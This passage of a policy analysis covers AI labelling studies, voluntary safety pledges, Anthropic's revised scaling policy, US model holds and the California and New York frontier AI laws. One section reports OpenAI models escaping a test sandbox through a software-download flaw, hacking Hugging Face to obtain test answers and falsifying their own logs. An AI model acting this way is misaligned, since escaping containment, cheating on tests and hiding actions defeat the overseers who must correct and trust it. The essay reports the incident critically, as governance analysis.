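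Of the people told that an AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it, whereas only 31% of those who saw no label guessed that the author was an AI. But the messages were about equally persuasive in every group. They raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could have reduced persuasion slightly, but probably by less than a fifth. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

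The study's design may have understated what labels can do. Its label described the AI as an expert, which is more flattering than a plain "AI-generated" label on a social network. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views and corrected factual errors in the texts. A reader who learns that an AI wrote a sound argument has little reason to reject it. Older participants responded somewhat less to the AI label than to the human one.

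Other experiments on text have produced conflicting results. Li and Yang, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, found no overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author rather than a human one. In another, disclosure made the source seem less competent but left people just as willing to use and share its advice. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People may say that an AI's argument is weaker and still move towards its conclusion, which only a before-and-after design like that of Gallegos and colleagues can detect.

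Labels can also reduce belief in true claims. Altay and Gilardi found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were accurate or written by a human, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A newspaper that discloses using AI to tidy a correct story could therefore lose readers' trust.

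The most worrying evidence on video comes from three preregistered experiments that the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky published in 2026, with between 175 and 275 participants each. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another wrong, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Many of those who read the warning, including some who said they believed it, still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information that people know to be false still affects their reasoning.

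In these experiments, the warning came before the video and was hard to miss. A small icon on a phone screen would probably have less effect, and YouTube's notice in the description even less. For someone shown confessing to a crime in a deepfake, a label is therefore a poor substitute for removing the video.

In two online survey experiments, general warnings about deepfakes made voters more likely to disbelieve real videos as well as fake ones, and did not help them tell the two apart. A label attached to a particular file avoids some of this damage if it is accurate.

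Incomplete labelling may also mislead people. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in experiments that putting warnings on some false news stories made people more likely to believe the false stories without warnings, apparently because readers assumed that somebody had checked them. If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels two thirds of AI images could make the remaining third more convincing. In March 2026, a LinkedIn user who had learned to trust the labels on images from Google and OpenAI would have seen no label on one from Meta.

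## Voluntary safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

Several of the companies that promised to label AI content had already made a broader pledge at the White House. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalty for breach, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

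### Eight promises to the White House

Some of the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) are specific enough to show when a company has broken them. The fourth commits companies to rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to including AI in a reward programme they already run. The sixth commits them to publishing a report on every significant new model, covering its limitations and the safety tests they ran. Anyone can check whether a company has such a programme or has published these reports.

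The seventh promise is much looser. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children and advancing privacy, among other aims. Abolishing the safety team would clearly breach this promise, but it is hard to think of other conduct that would.

In the July version, even the specific promises applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 did not have to publish a report. In September the White House changed the baseline to each company's own most advanced model. The sixth promise set no deadline for publishing a report, an omission that later mattered in a dispute over one of Google's models.

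### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

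The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study's abstract puts the average here at 17%, but its results section puts it at 22.9%. Only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. Eleven companies earned nothing, and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded

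(5 × 2) / (16 × 3) = 21%.

Companies did best on promises that also helped their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helped advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government, and eight companies had no evidence that they kept the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws.

A company could miss a point without breaching a commitment, because companies promised to publish evidence only under the sixth. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept their word without documenting it. Secrecy is easiest to defend for the security of model weights, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents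 the detection of child sexual abuse material. Companies that made no images or audio automatically got full scores for marking them.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members include the largest developers, which might have tested their models and published reports even without the pledge.

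The FTC does not appear to have brought the kind of deception case over these pledges that Kelley Drye thought possible.

### The Seoul deadline

Governments had also sought promises of access to unreleased models. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let their systems be tested before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

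At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on May 21, 2024, and others joined later. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the following summit, which France held in February 2025. The law firm Freshfields explains that a framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

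Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the French summit. xAI posted only a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It said a final version would follow within three months, but that version took six. Other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, missed the deadline altogether.

The deadline helped, since three large companies published their frameworks just in time, but progress then stalled. In March 2026 Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks, the same number as in May 2025 and fewer than had signed in Seoul.

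Companies could also meet the Seoul commitment by publishing a weak framework, because each decided for itself what counted as an intolerable risk. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control over the AI. Most frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, so an outsider could hardly show that a company had exceeded its limits.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

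Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a safety report and opened it to free users within days. The company called the release experimental and said it would publish the report when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short document, which outside experts found had too little detail to judge the model's risks. Google added detail later that month and published a full technical report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the safety pledge it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

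The White House text called for reports on "all new significant model public releases" but did not define a public release or say when a report was due. An ordinary reader would probably say that a model anyone can use for free has been released, and that a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. Google's reading was weak but possible. Critics could spot the missing report at once, but no court could decide between the two readings, so they could only complain.

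### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised that if a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic science background make a biological weapon, it would adopt stronger safeguards before going further. The company said at the time, in a passage reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

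In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised to compare each model in training with any model that needed the stronger ASL-3 level of security. If the new model was at least as capable and that security was not yet in place, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training".

A footnote weakened this promise. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also has a clause about rivals.

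Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, starts from this dependence on rivals. The company now divides its safety measures into those it plans to take whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the second group, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
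|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required, at minimum, for a model that dramatically speeds up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Risk reporting | Summaries when a model is deployed | An overall risk assessment every three to six months, with some redactions |
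| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

The second row has already become relevant, since Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable states "currently not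 possible".

A collective action problem underlies these reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

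Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had described the old promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

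Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But governments would have had reason to believe a warning that came with a pause, because pausing is costly to Anthropic. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

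Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it put into use in May 2025. A voluntary rule can change what a company does while its leaders want to follow it. But Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable, and before it reached the levels where keeping its promise to pause might have been ruinous, it removed the promise.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the rewrite. The board could approve it and only had to consult the trust. Employees could report breaches internally, but changing a rule by the proper procedure is not a breach. Anthropic had also promised to commission a yearly outside review, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

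A lawsuit would have faced similar obstacles. Ordinary users had no contract that included the policy. A regulator could have argued that the promise to pause misled customers, but the footnote had allowed for exceptions and Anthropic announced the change openly. The company also maintained that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. Even laws that bind developers to their published frameworks might not have helped, because Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet requirements such as California's.

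Publicity and the possible loss of customers or employees were the remaining means of enforcing voluntary pledges. Anthropic kept revising its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

In the summer of 2026 the US government showed that it could hold back a model without an AI safety law. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, partly in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Federation of American Scientists says the order asks companies to let the government assess unreleased frontier models for up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

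Formally, a developer could ignore all this. Frazier calls the section on reviewing models "conspicuously hands-off", since it required agencies to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered and then offer access. The order also expressly barred using that section to create a mandatory licence. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that the president could not have created one anyway without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt.

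The Commerce Department already had a different power in export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners and can apply even to those in the United States. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order followed reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

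The order did not mention Americans, but Anthropic could not easily tell which of its users were foreign nationals. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. The models returned on July 1.

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limit. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

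Adam Conner (2026), a technology policy expert at a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare. He argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence, but together the steps let the government decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. After June 12, every developer knew that releasing a model against the government's wishes could mean losing it within hours, so a request to wait was hard to refuse even though no rule required the company to agree.

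Conner is a critic of the administration, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, had called the programme a de facto involuntary system of preapproval in June, on the day OpenAI limited its launch. The order of events supports this conclusion, but there are only two cases, one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, including wanting to stay on good terms with a major customer.

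Calling the arrangement "licensing" may make it sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria and usually appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and in mid-October Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covered.

For a developer, the threat that the government will hold back a model is a much stronger constraint than the pledges of 2023. The government can hardly miss the launch of a major model, it can act the same day, and the company loses the revenue from its best product. The company also cannot rewrite the government's rule, as Anthropic's board can rewrite its own. But the threat does not necessarily make models safer. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, but notes that the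 administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Since the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer.

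## A California law that holds developers to their own safety frameworks

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, California had already begun to give safety frameworks legal force. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what they promise in it.

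### What developers owe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those for any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

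The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
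- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot that gives one person fatal medical advice is therefore outside the law, however careless its developer was.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets almost no minimum standards for that approach. For example, a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't have to hire any.

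The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and it could apparently start following a weaker rule several weeks before the public learns of it.

Developers must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day they deploy it. Large developers must summarise in it their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. This requirement would have made Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro much harder to defend. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so calling a free public release experimental would hardly have helped Google.

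Large developers must also send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models.

The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules cover interviews and blog posts as well as the required documents, but exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

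Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public will see only an anonymised annual summary of these reports, starting in 2027.

### Insiders who report a breach

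Outsiders can rarely detect a skipped test, so SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a serious danger. An employee who is punished can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter.

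These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a falsified test result isn't covered. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics were disappointed with these changes. "Illusion" is a little strong, since SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations but doesn't give them the additional rights.

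### A million dollars every eight minutes

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework, a false statement or a missing report. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. That quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company took in

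$17 billion ÷ 132,480 = about $128,000 per minute,

or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Suppose that launching a model one day early raised a company's revenue for that day by 1%. At Anthropic's size the gain would be about $1.85 million, so a single maximum fine would not deter the early launch even if the company were certain to pay it.

The total could be higher if a court found several violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts 60 days is one violation or 60. A developer would point out that the legislature made each day a separate violation in the AI Transparency Act but not in SB 53. SB 53 provides only for a fine, not for an order to stop a launch. But it leaves other laws intact, so the attorney general could probably seek such an order under the Unfair Competition Law.

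### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says OpenAI had no definitive proof of this level of ability but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three main hacking tests.

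The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that this rating required. The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The critics interpreted a High rating in cybersecurity as enough by itself to require these safeguards when a company used the model internally on a large scale.

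OpenAI had already addressed this point in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough. After the accusation, OpenAI said that proxy tests and internal experts supported this view and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

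The outcome depends almost entirely on which reading is correct. OpenAI was reviewing its employees' use of the model only after it happened, and acknowledged that this could not prevent harm well enough to meet the requirements of a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

Critics answered that the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some outside support. In April 2025, long before the dispute, a critical commentary on the blog LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but added "probably".

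The critics' stronger argument is that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had neither robust tests nor a robust threshold for this. In the section on hacking, it also says the model has "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers watched the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI assumed that the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but it did not make the same cautious assumption about autonomy, which would have triggered another safeguard.

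A court that accepted the critics' reading could find a violation even if OpenAI had sincerely misread its own framework, because the good-faith exception covers a company's statements about compliance but not a failure to comply.

No court has had to choose. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced any finding on the complaint. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53 or compel the office to respond. But it could compare OpenAI's published framework, which set out what the company had promised, with the published system card, which included the company's own account of what it had left undone.

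### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and taken more than 17,000 actions within hours. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off their usual safety filters. It had confined them to a network whose only outside link was a service for downloading software.

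The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach a machine with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI realised where it had come from. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity logs.

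At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury, and the models wanted test answers, not weights |
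| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

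The event fits the third definition best, except that the definition requires an injury. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments had limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* criticised this weakening in September 2025, before the governor signed the bill.

The fourth definition is more open to argument than the state's answer suggests. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and falsifying logs was not part of the exercise. The remaining condition is that the deception must demonstrate a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. A model attacking another company without human direction seems to be some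 evidence of that risk, although this attack did limited damage. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local only that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Under the state's reading of the law, a developer whose models attacked a less watchful company could have kept quiet without breaking any reporting rule. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own, which SB 53 did not cover either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the same attack was reportable in the EU, though future ones may not be.

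An incident that falls below the reporting threshold can still involve a breach of the company's framework. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in internal use, which were at issue in the February complaint. If the attorney general had obtained a ruling on that complaint by the spring, OpenAI would have known before the July test whether its framework required those safeguards. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

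### The amendments OpenAI requested

On August 21, 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had fought an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted two main changes:

1. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, such as conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information.
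2. They would have to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that a model could not get around internal controls.

The first change would close much of the gap, because it covers what a model could do, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But the state would learn what the monitoring found only if the legislature also changed the definition of a reportable incident.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cites Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. This objection is much weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

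The request came ten days before the legislative session ended on August 31, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes dozens of AI and privacy bills from the last day of the session, including two on independent verification of AI systems.

In response to critics, Newsom's office told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires an annual review, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to consider the definition of a critical safety incident separately.

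OpenAI could change its own rules much faster. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 19 the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error, and was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

### The incentive to promise less

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that companies left to write their own binding rules will choose weak ones. Her main example is Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 but complies with it through its Frontier Compliance Framework, not its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the framework shortly before the law took effect, and Gallagher describes it as much less detailed than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding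 safeguards attached to them.

OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, very close to the statute's. A company may reasonably want one document that follows the structure of the law, so having a second isn't necessarily an evasion, but it is unclear which promises the state can enforce. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that a detailed policy counts even if the company has labelled it voluntary. No court appears to have ruled on this.

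Precise promises carry the most legal risk. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to coding models. Under SB 53, the attorney general could compare the two numbers and would need little other evidence, so a cautious lawyer would now advise leaving such a threshold out of a framework.

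Companies can also influence when they have to report on a model. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough.

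Defenders of the law consider this flexibility useful. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, doubts that legislators can define best practices for such a fast-changing technology, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a source of evidence for later regulation. In their November 2026 study of how to implement the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but acknowledge that California must still ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

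The record so far supports part of this defence. Published frameworks and model reports gave critics something specific to check in February, and a company that fabricates a safety test now risks an investigation as well as bad publicity. The attorney general can demand internal records, which may worry a developer more than the fine does. But the law produced no incident report about the most important event of its first year, and it does little about a company that honestly describes a weak plan. To address this, Gallagher proposes that an expert body write minimum standards under government supervision, as one does for US accounting rules. Ball's objection that legislators should not write technical standards would not apply to such a body. A simpler change would be to require a waiting period between publishing a weaker framework and adopting it, which would at least prevent a developer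 from loosening a rule during the week of a launch.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. According to San Francisco Public Press, it set larger fines, covered some models derived from the most advanced ones and required companies to report incidents that had only the potential for serious harm.

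New York governors can negotiate amendments before they sign a bill. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that Hochul might do this to bring the two laws closer together. She did so when she signed the act that December, though her announcement still listed several differences between them.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as announced at signing |
|---|---|---|
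| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services assesses large developers |

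The higher fine changes little, since Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 23 minutes. The new office could matter more. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and specialists who read every framework are more likely to notice a weak or broken promise than prosecutors who wait for complaints. The office's effect will depend on its staff and on how much internal evidence it can obtain. The shorter deadline helps only with incidents that meet the definition, and the 2025 bill is a poor guide to which incidents qualify because of the late negotiations.

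Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, which adds a requirement for outside audits. The Next Web reports that OpenAI supported both the New York and the Illinois laws. It calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become a national standard.

### The threat from Washington

Congress could override all of these laws, because a valid federal statute takes precedence over conflicting state law. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked it to do so. Gallagher points out that the White House's recommendations would have preempted state AI laws without creating any federal duty to publish a framework or have it verified. If Congress had adopted them, developers' frameworks would have become voluntary again. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

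The president can't repeal a state law alone. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force would still have to persuade a court that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. On September 30, 2026, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies had begun working to adopt the resulting framework. That framework is voluntary and does not displace state law, and the day after the meeting California was demanding more information from OpenAI.

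SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services has designated it. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chooses a designated standard and fails to meet it violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance, if designated, would become enforceable against developers that chose it.

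The similarity of the state laws gives them some political protection against preemption. The usual argument for preemption is that companies cannot cope with 50 different sets of rules, and MultiState expected that aligning New York's law with California's would weaken that argument. But a company that already publishes one framework for several states would gain little from preemption beyond avoiding the risk that a state might enforce that framework.

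## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

California holds a developer to its own safety framework. The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models create, whatever the developers promised in their frameworks. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes in detail how to do this. If a company signs the code, the regulator can judge the company against it.

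### What the Act requires

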